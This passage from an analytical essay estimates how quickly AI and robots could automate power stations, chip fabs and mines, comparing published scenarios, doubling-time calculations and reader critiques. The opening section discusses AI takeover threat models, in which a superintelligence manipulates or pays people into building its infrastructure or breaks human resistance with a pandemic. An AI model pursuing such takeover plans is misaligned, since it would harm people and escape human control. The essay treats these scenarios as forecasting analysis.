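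If a machine could gather its own materials and energy and copy itself, like the grass in Kokotajlo's comparison, there would be no sequence of industries to automate. There would be one delay, until the machine was invented, rather than a gap between automating each system and the next. Until then, the AI would still depend on whoever ran its data centres, the grid and the laboratory.

Chips might depend on their existing supply chain the longest. Air contains almost no silicon or copper, so an AI that made everything from air would need computers built from other materials. Sable builds a new kind of computer. An AI that couldn't build one would still have a few years before its existing chips wore out.

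*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the technology is possible. Living cells already contain general-purpose factories called ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins. Proteins help build harder materials such as bone and wood. An AI could design proteins that work as tools, use them to make smaller and stiffer tools, and eventually make machines that place individual atoms, a process called mechanosynthesis.

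They argue that evolution would be unlikely to find this route even if it were fairly easy. Evolution keeps a change only if it is useful at once, and a half-built arm for moving atoms is useless. It also works mostly with proteins, which fold into shape under weak forces and are easy to alter by mutation. An engineer can plan several steps ahead and use materials as strong as diamond.

The hourly doubling comes from *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines of this kind using deliberately conservative assumptions. Small machines can work fast because their parts travel short distances. A speck a thousandth of a millimetre across that doubled in mass every hour would grow to about a million tons in 80 hours.

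The limited supply of sunlight would soon slow this growth. Full sun delivers about a kilowatt per square metre. Machines that captured a fifth of it could turn carbon dioxide into roughly 22 grams of solid carbon per square metre in an hour. They could double hourly only while they formed a layer less than a hundredth of a millimetre thick, so to keep doubling they would have to spread over new ground. The available energy allows very fast growth at first, but this does not help estimate how long the invention would take.

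MIRI expects any period in which a superintelligence needs people to be brief. Its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* gives two reasons that don't require molecular machines. Companies have an incentive to hand control of infrastructure to AI, and a superintelligence could pay or manipulate people into helping it build its own. The first reason is weak, because an AI that controls a grid may still need people to repair the lines. The second accounts for the physical work, but the AI would need its helpers for as long as the building took. MIRI argues that people build far more slowly than physics allows, citing algae, as *AI 2027* does, and trees, which make wood largely out of air. It doesn't say how many months or years "brief" means.

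Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to their book that its takeover story deliberately does not depend on a general ability to build things atom by atom, and that humanity would lose even if the AI lacked that ability. In the story, the AI Sable breaks human resistance with a pandemic and androids before it makes its first molecular machine.

### How long the invention would take

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale, argues in detail against a quick invention. It traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project begun in the early 2000s by Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had also worked on the NASA lunar factory. They planned to show that mechanosynthesis worked on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory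 that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

The project never completed the first step. One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms stick to the tool as well as to the surface, so the tool tends to pull them off again. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper found that the germanium tool always worked, which the physicist finds hard to believe. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was extremely hard to image, and without an image nobody could tell whether the atoms had landed. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

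The physicist guesses that Drexler's kind of nanofactory is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Advanced AI would help, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and good simulations can take weeks. An AI could build automated laboratories to get round this, but that would be a large project in itself, and it would have to use ordinary technology.

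Commenters replied that the post is mostly about how fast people would get there, while Yudkowsky's claim is about superintelligence. They have a point, since most of the post's discussion of AI covers only the next decade and assumes no rapid self-improvement. Its view of AI assistance is also dated, because the physicist was using ChatGPT mainly to speed up coding and write applications. Another commenter argued that an AI wouldn't need diamond because it could use heavily engineered bacteria instead. Bacteria would avoid the sticky-tool problem, but to replace the industrial chain they would also have to make or maintain computers, which no bacteria do today.

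In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about slow experiments by comparing research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster would shorten the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, and even instant travel would leave an hour in the shop. But they argue that a superintelligence could also shorten the time spent on experiments, which corresponds to the hour in the shop. It could get more out of existing data, run many rough tests at once, invent faster tests, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

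The same arithmetic shows how much these methods would have to achieve. Suppose the invention would take people 60 years, including six years of physical work that faster thinking could not shorten. An AI that thought instantly would still need those six years. To finish in one year, it would have to cut the physical work from six years to one.

Their historical examples don't show savings on that scale. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, a saving of 13 per cent, although researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 and had no test on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful physicists could already see from Mercury's orbit that it was right. This is good evidence that a clever reasoner can learn a lot from old observations, but weaker evidence about building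 machines, where the difficulty may lie in a contaminated sample or a surface that nobody can see.

Cotra thinks small self-replicating machines based on biology could make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do. In this scenario, superintelligent systems would direct people and robots in the laboratory. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

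Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates AI research. It treats how long those AIs would then need to develop a particular technology as a separate question, and complains that almost nobody has tried to estimate the answer. It regards the growth rates of living things as weak evidence on that question.

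Engineers have sometimes predicted technologies long before anyone could build them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. To estimate how much AI would shorten such a delay, Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, assuming a number, speed and skill level for the AIs, and working out how long they would take to develop it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones could too. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

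## Slower build-ups: AI 2040, A History of the Future and Android Dreams

The whole physical build-up takes two and a half years in *AI 2027*, but ten or twenty in other scenarios. It is slower in *AI 2040* because governments limit the number of robots, and in *Android Dreams* because robots are slow to learn new jobs.

### AI 2040 and its limit on robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its full title is *AI 2040: Plan A* because the team recommends this course rather than predicting it, though it considers the story plausible enough to aim for. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts, objects that readers can't easily tell the hopes from the forecasts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The distinction is fairly clear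 for robots, since the limits on them are proposals and the demand to exceed those limits is a forecast.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI improve until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts, and hold it there while they work to make it safe. Meanwhile AI-run industry grows quickly, but only in special economic zones which, unlike those in *AI 2027*, all parties monitor.

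According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the scenario allows production of robots and computing power to quadruple each year at most. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100s. Companies want many more robots than that, so a permit for each robot costs around $200,000. The US economy grows by a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every fourteen months. According to a footnote in *AI 2040*, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 per cent a year on average.

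The cap still lets the number of robots quadruple every year, which means doubling every six months. *AI 2027* estimates that a robot economy relying on its own output would take about a year to double. The cap only slows robot makers if they could otherwise grow even faster, presumably by buying parts and factories from the human economy. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy now produces in a year. Companies would pay that much only if robots could already do far more jobs than the cap allows, so the law causes much of the deployment gap in this scenario.

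The reviewer expects US growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year, and would have expected permits to cost more. Mowshowitz thinks the economic projections are too optimistic but not crazy, and that the plan would survive much weaker growth. The reviewer also doubts that the two countries could agree on caps. Caps that allowed an equal number of robots per person would reduce China's lead, but the US would object to caps based on the number each country already has. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

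### Power, fabs and mines under the cap

Neither Alexander nor the reviewer gives separate dates for when power stations, fabs and mines run without people, but the caps allow a rough estimate of when each industry has to expand.

Electricity supply has to expand early. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 implies about 600 watts per H100-equivalent of computing power, so 5 billion H100-equivalents would draw 3,000 gigawatts, more than twice the present capacity of all US power stations. If chips became five times as efficient by 2032, the same computing power would still need 600 gigawatts, or around 40 per cent of present US capacity. The AIs in *AI 2027* rely on the existing grid, but AIs with that much demand could not do so for long.

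Fabs also have to expand early. If world production grew from 60 million H100 equivalents in 2027 at the 25 per cent a year Dean expected, and the chips got no better, fabs would make about 615 million more by the end of 2032. For the US alone to reach 5 billion, the new chips would have to be about eight times as powerful, or the world would need far more fabs than Dean expected.

This growth is part of the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement notes that AI in the scenario improves mostly through more computing power, because the treaty deliberately slows the search for better algorithms. Another commenter would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Under that policy, companies would have much less reason to build fabs and power stations early, or to put robots in them.

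The treaty also gives governments a reason to keep people in fabs and data centres after robots could replace them. In Alexander's account, auditors in the fabs check where new chips go, and guards check for USB drives on people entering or leaving the data centres. The LessWrong reviewer writes that the robot cap helps prevent anyone from quickly rebuilding fabs if the deal breaks down. The plan also provides for bombing the robots in that case, or having them destroy themselves. A government this worried about robots building fabs might well automate chip fabrication last. It could instead let robots do all the repairs and keep people only as inspectors, who aren't needed to run the fab.

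According to *AI 2027*, robots need their own raw materials once their economy is as large as the human one. If the whole world grew at the American rate from 2033, its output would rise about sixty-fold in seven years, so a 200-fold rise over the decade would require output to triple between 2030 and 2032. New industry would then overtake the old economy by about 2032 and, by this rule, would need its own mines by then. The date would be later if much of the new output were software, medical research and other work that uses little metal.

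By the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is still more than 20 million people, many times the number who work in American power stations, fabs and mines today. The figure therefore doesn't show whether this infrastructure still has a full staff or needs no workers at all.

### Can automated researchers produce capable robots?

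A LessWrong commenter asked whether the scenario's physical growth rests on unstated assumptions that depend on each other. One is that investors keep paying for data centres until AI earns enough to justify the cost. Another is that shortages of grid connections, power, memory, packaging or fabs do not hold back computing power for years. A third is that robots learn to build and run power plants, fabs, mines and robot factories without waiting for unpredictable breakthroughs in dexterity, long-term reliability and adapting to new situations. The commenter also suspected some circularity, because the scenario uses fast robot growth to justify the growth in computing power that makes further AI progress possible.

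Kokotajlo replied that an investment slump is possible but that he doesn't expect one. He wrote that AI companies seem close to automating AI research and large amounts of white-collar work, so their revenue should keep growing very fast. He agreed that all those bottlenecks exist, but thinks they aren't severe enough to prevent the growth rates in the scenario. He also thinks that if AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, they are probably close to having robots that can reliably build and run power plants, fabs and mines.

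Another commenter doubted that the money would last. The largest cloud companies invested $148.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $12 billion a quarter in May. The commenter suspected that slower growth in spending would make computing power grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of doubling. But this compares one AI company's revenue with the spending of a whole industry that has many other customers.

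A commenter who has spent a lot of time in industrial environments rejected the steps from automated AI research to robots and from robots to a robot-driven economy. The commenter argued that factories have a huge range of problems and that even basic tasks can need an expert. Folding sheet metal, for example, is very difficult for machine learning. Even in an extremely aggressive case, the commenter wrote, permits, raw materials and logistics mean that factories that build themselves would take years to start running, and a robotics company founded today would take until about 2040 to mature.

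The commenter supports that last estimate with the history of two companies. SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only then reaching its public offering, and Uber, founded in 2009, took until 2023 to make a profit. These milestones are poor measures of how fast a technology develops, because SpaceX put a rocket into orbit in 2008 and Uber was carrying passengers long before it made money. The point about sheet metal is better evidence because it concerns what machines can do.

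Kokotajlo doesn't explain in his reply why the two abilities should arrive together, but AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, must already be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and learning continually. It could use those skills to operate machinery. Language models already run robot arms and fly drones, though mostly by making the high-level decisions.

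However, AI research is much narrower than remote work as a whole. An AI could write code, design experiments and train better models without being able to control anything in real time. Kokotajlo's inference then needs another step, in which the automated researchers solve robotics. They might do this quickly if robotics mainly lacks good ideas. If it mainly lacks recordings of physical work, they would have to wait for robots or people to produce them, although better algorithms could reduce the number needed. The same question applies to Cotra's similar inference.

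### Evidence that would decide the dispute

The clearest test would be for an AI company to put its best general model in charge of robots in a working factory that supplied none of the model's training data, and count how often people had to step in over several months. If the number fell sharply with each new model, Kokotajlo would probably be right. Robots could then move into fabs, mines and power stations at about the same time, and the capability gaps would be short. If the company had to collect new data for every plant and every task, the industrial commenter would be right, and the four systems would be automated one by one.

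The timing will also help test the inference. Kokotajlo's team expects superintelligence by 2030 if governments do nothing, so AI should take over AI research before then. If robots still couldn't repair unfamiliar machines a few years after that, the inference would look wrong. We couldn't judge it much sooner, because "probably close" is vague.

Robots could become skilled but remain scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output of all robot types combined doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that around 17,000 are made a year now. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. To reach 70 million a year, humanoid output would have to quadruple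 every year for six years. If most of the 80 million American robots in *AI 2040* are humanoids, production would have to start growing at that pace almost at once. Sales in 2027 and 2028 will show whether production is growing that fast.

Electricity may be a harder constraint, so Kokotajlo could be wrong about the bottlenecks even if he is right about the robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models a US economy that machines already run without people, and finds that energy production would still take about four years to double. The economy starts out making too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, far more slowly than US output grows in *AI 2040*. Output can grow faster than energy use for a while, especially if much of it is software, but data centres with 5 billion H100s' worth of chips would need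 a great deal of new power by 2032.

### A History of the Future

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* covers almost the same years as *AI 2040*. Its AIs are broadly aligned with what people want, so they have no reason to prepare for a world without people. The last human jobs in a mine or a fab could survive as long as the owners found people cheaper than robots.

The order of automation would still affect how much power people have over each other. One reader of the scenario wants citizens to secure guaranteed support now, perhaps through a US constitutional amendment, because it would be harder to get once they are no longer economically productive. People who still run the power stations can go on strike, which gives them bargaining power that people living on government payments lack. The reader thinks such guarantees would matter more in autocracies, since voters in a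 democracy keep some power even if nobody needs their work.

### Android Dreams, from parcels to mines

*Android Dreams* (2025) forecasts that AI-controlled robots will produce half the world's GDP by 2045. Its author draws on conversations with researchers and on experience at Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot project and the robotics company Dyna. The story uses invented companies and divides the years from 2026 into three overlapping periods.

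| Period | Work that robots take over | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | Sorting packages, folding laundry and towels, simple food processing | Collecting data for each task and fitting robots into each workplace |
| 2027–2032 | Manufacturing and farming | Recording people at each job before robots can do it |
| 2031–2045 | Most physical work, including mining, construction and housework | The number of robots that factories can make |

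The author argues for this order by explaining how robots learn. Language models learned from an internet's worth of text, but the largest collection of robot actions is less than 0.01 per cent of that size. Robots can't make up for the missing data by trial and error, because billions of attempts would take too long in the real world. Companies therefore begin with tasks that vary little. An American start-up called Waytek has people steer robots by remote control, records what they do and trains a model to imitate them. Its robots start at 80 per cent of human performance and reach 95 per cent of human speed over several years. By 2030 Waytek has more than 100,000 robots at work, but people still supervise them and help when they get stuck.

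Recording by remote control costs too much for harder jobs. A rival company, Noumena, instead films people at work, using two to four $75 cameras per worker rather than equipment costing $40,000. Its humanoid robots learn factory and farm work from these films. Miners and builders keep their jobs longer because their work is more difficult. Robots can do most jobs in unfamiliar places only after 2031, when an AI company works out how to train them on ordinary video.

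Data is a good reason to expect package sorting to be automated before factory work. The author gives less reason for putting factories before mines, writing only that simpler tasks come first, "as one would expect". Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry puts mines before factories. Mining also includes many different jobs, and driving a truck along a fixed route may be easier to learn than assembling a gearbox, while repairing a broken conveyor underground may be harder.

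In this scenario, the late automation of mining slows everything else. Robots learn all the tasks needed to make more robots by the early 2030s, but production doesn't become self-reinforcing until between 2035 and 2040, 10 to 15 years after the scenario's publication. The author attributes the delay to factory design, organisation, older machinery and above all raw materials, whose supply still depends on human labour. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, mines staffed by people supply the early robot economy without holding it back. The two scenarios differ on how quickly such mines could increase their output.

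Governments change the order a little. China subsidises factory automation and gets ahead. The US responds by subsidising actuators, the motorised joints that make up 30 to 50 per cent of a robot's cost, and by supporting robots for mining, construction and metal processing. Human labour makes up about 60 per cent of the cost of making an actuator, so removing all of it would make the whole robot only 18 to 30 per cent cheaper. Higher production should help more, because the author expects costs to fall by 20 per cent each time output doubles. In the story, the price of one kind of precision gear falls from $250 to $100, which would take about four doublings at that rate.

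### Skill, capital or policy?

In *Android Dreams*, robot skill determines the order of automation until about 2031. After that, robots can do nearly everything and factory capacity is the limit, so the order depends on capital. Permits play almost no part, and subsidies mostly affect which country gets ahead.

Policy matters most in *AI 2040*. The treaty fixes the number of robots, and the price of permits determines which jobs they do first. At $200,000 per permit, a company would put its robots where each one earned the most, such as in a fab where a stopped machine is very expensive. A mine with cheap labour might wait years for robots, even if they could already do all its work. Policy would have a similar influence in L Rudolf L's world, where obedient AIs would presumably follow whatever rules people set for the mines and fabs.

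A cap on robots can change the order of automation only if robots are good enough for their numbers to reach it. If Waytek's 100,000 robots quadrupled every year from 2030, the company would have 1.6 million in 2032, a fiftieth of the American cap in *AI 2040*. Even with ten rivals of the same size, the country would be using less than a quarter of its permits, so they would be almost worthless. Mines would still lack a robot that could do the work.

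## Estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Scenario writers can choose how fast robots multiply, but two groups of researchers have tried to calculate it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots able to do all the work of making robots could double in number in about a year. Epoch AI looks at the earlier period when people still build the robots, and finds that the need for new factories and a shortage of precision gears would hold back production for the first few years.

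### Directed people, then robots, then nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* in May 2025 as a rough research note and warned that they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers and build the factories that make more robots. In the third, molecular machines (nanotechnology) take over construction.

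Each stage covers the whole economy, and the stages differ in who or what does the physical work. A miner and a fab technician both take instructions from an AI in the first stage, and robots replace both of them in the second. The stages therefore don't put power stations, fabs and mines in any order. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that early robots may specialise in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable. But robots need metal, electricity and chips, so this is a reason to automate the whole supply chain. One reader suggested that robots would go first to places that have long been short of workers, such as fab assembly lines and rare-earth extraction. In that case, parts of chip fabrication and parts of mining would both be automated early.

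The second stage also begins gradually. People at first keep the tasks where they have the largest advantage over robots, then lose them one by one. A mine could be mostly robotic for years before it had infrastructure autonomy.

Davidson and Hadshar argue for only one order, in which cognitive work is automated before physical work, for the reasons of range, data and friction given earlier. They also expect physical automation to go more slowly once it starts. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI.

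Davidson and Hadshar add that the technology behind AI improves faster than robots do. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while the doubling time for robots is perhaps one to four years. The two-year figure for chips may be too short. A reader noticed that the recent points on the chart behind it fit a doubling every four or five years, and Davidson and Hadshar agreed. If the slower figure is right, chips improve no faster than robots, and this part of the argument depends on algorithms.

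### Ten times the output from better-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage would raise physical output about tenfold through three gains. AI instruction would make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive, matching today's top firms. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains give a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten.

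The multiplication works only if machines and materials keep up with the workers. One reader pointed out that metal works, chemical plants and most mines already run day and night, so better instructions would add little to their output. The reader estimated that factories making finished goods run about 100 hours a week. Running them all 168 hours would raise output by about two-thirds. The reader thought a tenfold gain was feasible only if factories switched from cars and appliances to more valuable products such as robots.

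The same reader expected much larger gains in repair and maintenance. If so, the first stage would affect the four systems unevenly. Data centres and power stations could soon manage with fewer people, because much of the work there is upkeep. Mines and refineries would need new equipment before they could produce much more.

Others thought the estimate too low. David Manheim objected to the assumption that workers' productivity follows a normal distribution, in which nobody is very far above average. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output much further. Benjamin Todd answered that studies of output usually find a normal distribution, except in elite knowledge work. Another reader suggested that a company could hire low-paid workers in a country such as India and use AI to make them very productive. Davidson and Hadshar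 replied that their figure makes more sense for the United States and might be too conservative elsewhere, but weren't sure that instruction alone would bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best.

One reader doubted that AI would use human workers at all. People need practice to do a physical task well, and a superintelligence would keep changing the tasks, so it might prefer to adapt old machinery and drones. Another expected directed labour and full automation to run side by side, with new automated zones growing while existing plants kept their staff. AI would need time to learn the unwritten tricks of an old plant, such as which screw to tighten before starting a machine. This overlap seems more likely than a clean succession of stages, and *AI 2027* describes something similar.

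### A doubling time from factory accounts

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the second stage in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of AI to control it.

One method compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, an economy of such factories could double in a year. If it produces half as much, doubling takes two years. The formula is therefore

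doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year.

Davidson and Hadshar print this fraction upside down but use it correctly in their examples. They put the value added by US manufacturing in 2022 at $2.6 billion and its physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, but the ratio is the same. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

They then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour costs, but automated factories could run through the night, which they expect to outweigh the labour costs. Management by very capable AIs might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

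This estimate assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged this in a reply to a reader, noting that people today consume about 80 per cent of output and reinvest only 20 per cent. If that continued, growth would be five times slower, so a doubling time of one year would become five years. An AI that had already taken over could reinvest nearly everything, but a company could not if its customers wanted robots to do their housework.

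The calculation also covers only manufacturing, which includes fabs but not mines or power stations. Manufacturers buy ore and electricity from other industries, whose equipment is not part of the $5.4 trillion. When a reader objected that robot factories can't make more factories without resources, Davidson and Hadshar replied that their estimate implicitly covers resources, because some of the world's capital could go into mining. That would be true of a figure for the whole economy, but theirs is for US manufacturing. Power stations cost a lot relative to the value they add each year, so including them would probably lengthen the doubling time. However, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports that Damon Binder's model, which uses data on what each industry buys from the others, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

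### A robot that pays for itself in five months

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of making another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours as an average worker and is twice as productive, so it does $240,000 of work a year. They assume it costs $100,000, within a current range of $30,000 to $150,000, so it would pay for itself in five months.

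Robots have since become cheaper. Humanoid.guide's *Machina 2026* reports that Walmart lists one humanoid, the Unitree G1, for $40,000. At that price, the payback time would fall to two months. But Epoch AI notes that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. The payback calculation should use the price of a robot that can do a whole job.

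Davidson and Hadshar themselves think five months is too short, partly because the current price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner can spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each factory would have to pay for itself within a year, and this part of the price would rise tenfold. If the number had to double every two years, this part would rise fivefold. In two years a robot would do $480,000 of work, nearly five times its original price, so it could almost cover the higher cost even if the factory accounted for the whole price.

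Building quickly also costs more. A new factory takes one to two years to build today, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. These two corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might be half the cost of making a robot.

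They give this method less weight than the factory accounts. Another weakness is that it values a robot's work at a human wage, but wages for that work would probably fall as robots became common. The growth of a robot economy depends on how much robot labour, material and machine time it takes to make another robot, and today's prices are a rough guide to that.

The article's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, while its appendix concludes that it would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix adds that growth could be faster at first because people would help and could convert existing factories. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand, and the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. One year seems possible if AI runs the economy well and very little is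 consumed, but a few years seems more likely if people still consume much of what the economy makes.

### Learning curves and the speed limit

The doubling time would stay the same if robot technology did, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shorten, because products usually get cheaper as an industry gains experience. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the robots can double in half the time. They collect studies of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is about three doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, and 2 to 10 for energy. For robots, they expect between one and five.

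Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and costs and doubling time both halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. After a little over five years there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes about six weeks. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so the pattern must break before then.

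Davidson and Hadshar, like Kokotajlo and colleagues, use living things to estimate the limit on how fast robots could multiply. Bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, but fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. They therefore proposed a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that this was like using the cheetah to set a limit on the speed of a machine. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that they were wrong to call it an upper bound. They now think the true limit could be faster, if engineers outdo evolution, or slower, if nothing as simple as a fruit fly could rebuild an economy.

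They also check whether robots would fill the Earth before reaching such speeds. Five per cent of the sunlight hitting the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If cost halves with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours.

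This result depends heavily on starting from humanoids, which are a new product. People have built mines and power stations for much longer and on a far larger scale, so each doubling of experience takes much more construction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The table applies their learning curves to both starting points, using the factor of 1,000 for energy.

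| Doublings needed to halve costs | Final doubling time if humanoids grow a billionfold | Final doubling time if the economy grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3 months |

Weeks or months are therefore easier to justify than days if the whole economy has to grow together. Davidson and Hadshar accept that their calculation ignores factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these could slow the rest if its costs fell more slowly. On their list, energy industries are at the slow end and computer chips are the fastest, with costs halving after only 0.2 doublings of research spending. A reader found that chip costs halve after about two doublings of the number of chips made, much like other hardware.

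A superintelligence might also learn faster than the human industries in these studies. One reader of the article argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot and so need fewer doublings to halve its costs. Davidson and Hadshar at first expected a single jump instead, followed by improvement at the usual rate. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much per robot, it might reach a doubling time of one month with 10 billion robots rather than 100 billion. The reader compared a superintelligence to engineers who use physics to build a rope bridge on the first try, when earlier people might have needed a thousand attempts. Davidson and Hadshar conceded that a permanently steeper curve was plausible. Their article assumes AI only as good as top human experts, so its dates would be too late for a world with superintelligence.

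### Solar panels and mines

Several readers thought the estimates were much too fast. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called Davidson and Hadshar's claims "super unlikely" and asked whether they would bet on them. Others gave reasons, mostly about energy and raw materials.

One objection is that a solar panel takes between one and four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, according to a review that a reader cited. A solar-powered factory that builds a copy of itself must make panels for the copy as well as everything else. If the panels took a year to generate the energy used to make them, and half of the factory's energy went into other things, the factory would need two years to double.

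Other readers replied that no law of physics sets the payback time at a year. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a couple of days on sunlight, and much of the energy used to make a solar panel goes into its glass, which a thinner design could avoid. These are good points about the eventual limit, but the one-year estimate assumes today's technology, and today's panels would struggle to support growth that fast. Robots could use gas, wind or existing power stations at first, although a growing robot economy would soon need more of those too.

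Mines raise a similar problem. According to one reader, a new mine takes more than four years to plan, permit and build, even after exploration. Davidson and Hadshar answered that a long construction time does not prevent fast growth. If a mine took three years to build and the number of robots doubled every year, the robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. They thought industry could afford this because mines cost much less than the rest of industry.

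The arithmetic is right, but it implies that a planner who expected annual doublings would start building mines very early. To have eight times as many mines in three years, the robots must start seven new mines for every existing one while the economy is still an eighth of its future size. If mines made up 3 per cent of all physical capital, the new ones would cost about a fifth as much as all the capital that existed at the start. In *AI 2027*, human mines supply the robots until the robot economy is as large as the human one. That could work only if the AIs had started building mines years beforehand or could open them much faster than people do.

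Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials will run short, because shortages have never capped economic growth in the past; people found new deposits, used less or switched to other materials. A reader accepted this for the next tenfold increase in output but was less sure about the next thousandfold. The economy has grown by a factor of only 10,000 to 100,000 since farming began, so past experience covers a limited range.

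Davidson discussed the subject again in January 2026 with his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill, on the organisation's podcast, *ForeCast*. *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers the case for weekly doubling times, the limits that natural resources impose, and why self-reinforcing growth is more likely in physical industry than in software. Better software still has to run on the available chips, whereas an industry that makes its own machines can keep growing until energy or materials run short.

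Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still become industrially dominant. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could match a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to hold down consumption, which could bring reinvestment much closer to the 100 per cent that the one-year estimate requires.

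### Robot production with human workers

The estimates so far start when robots can already do all the work. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière, starts earlier. It assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, making demand for them almost unlimited, but that human engineers, managers and factory workers still build them. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots.

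| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The three-year average across all five types is a poor guide to an industrial explosion, since most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The six-month figure for humanoids is also unreliable, because doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Epoch AI trusts the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

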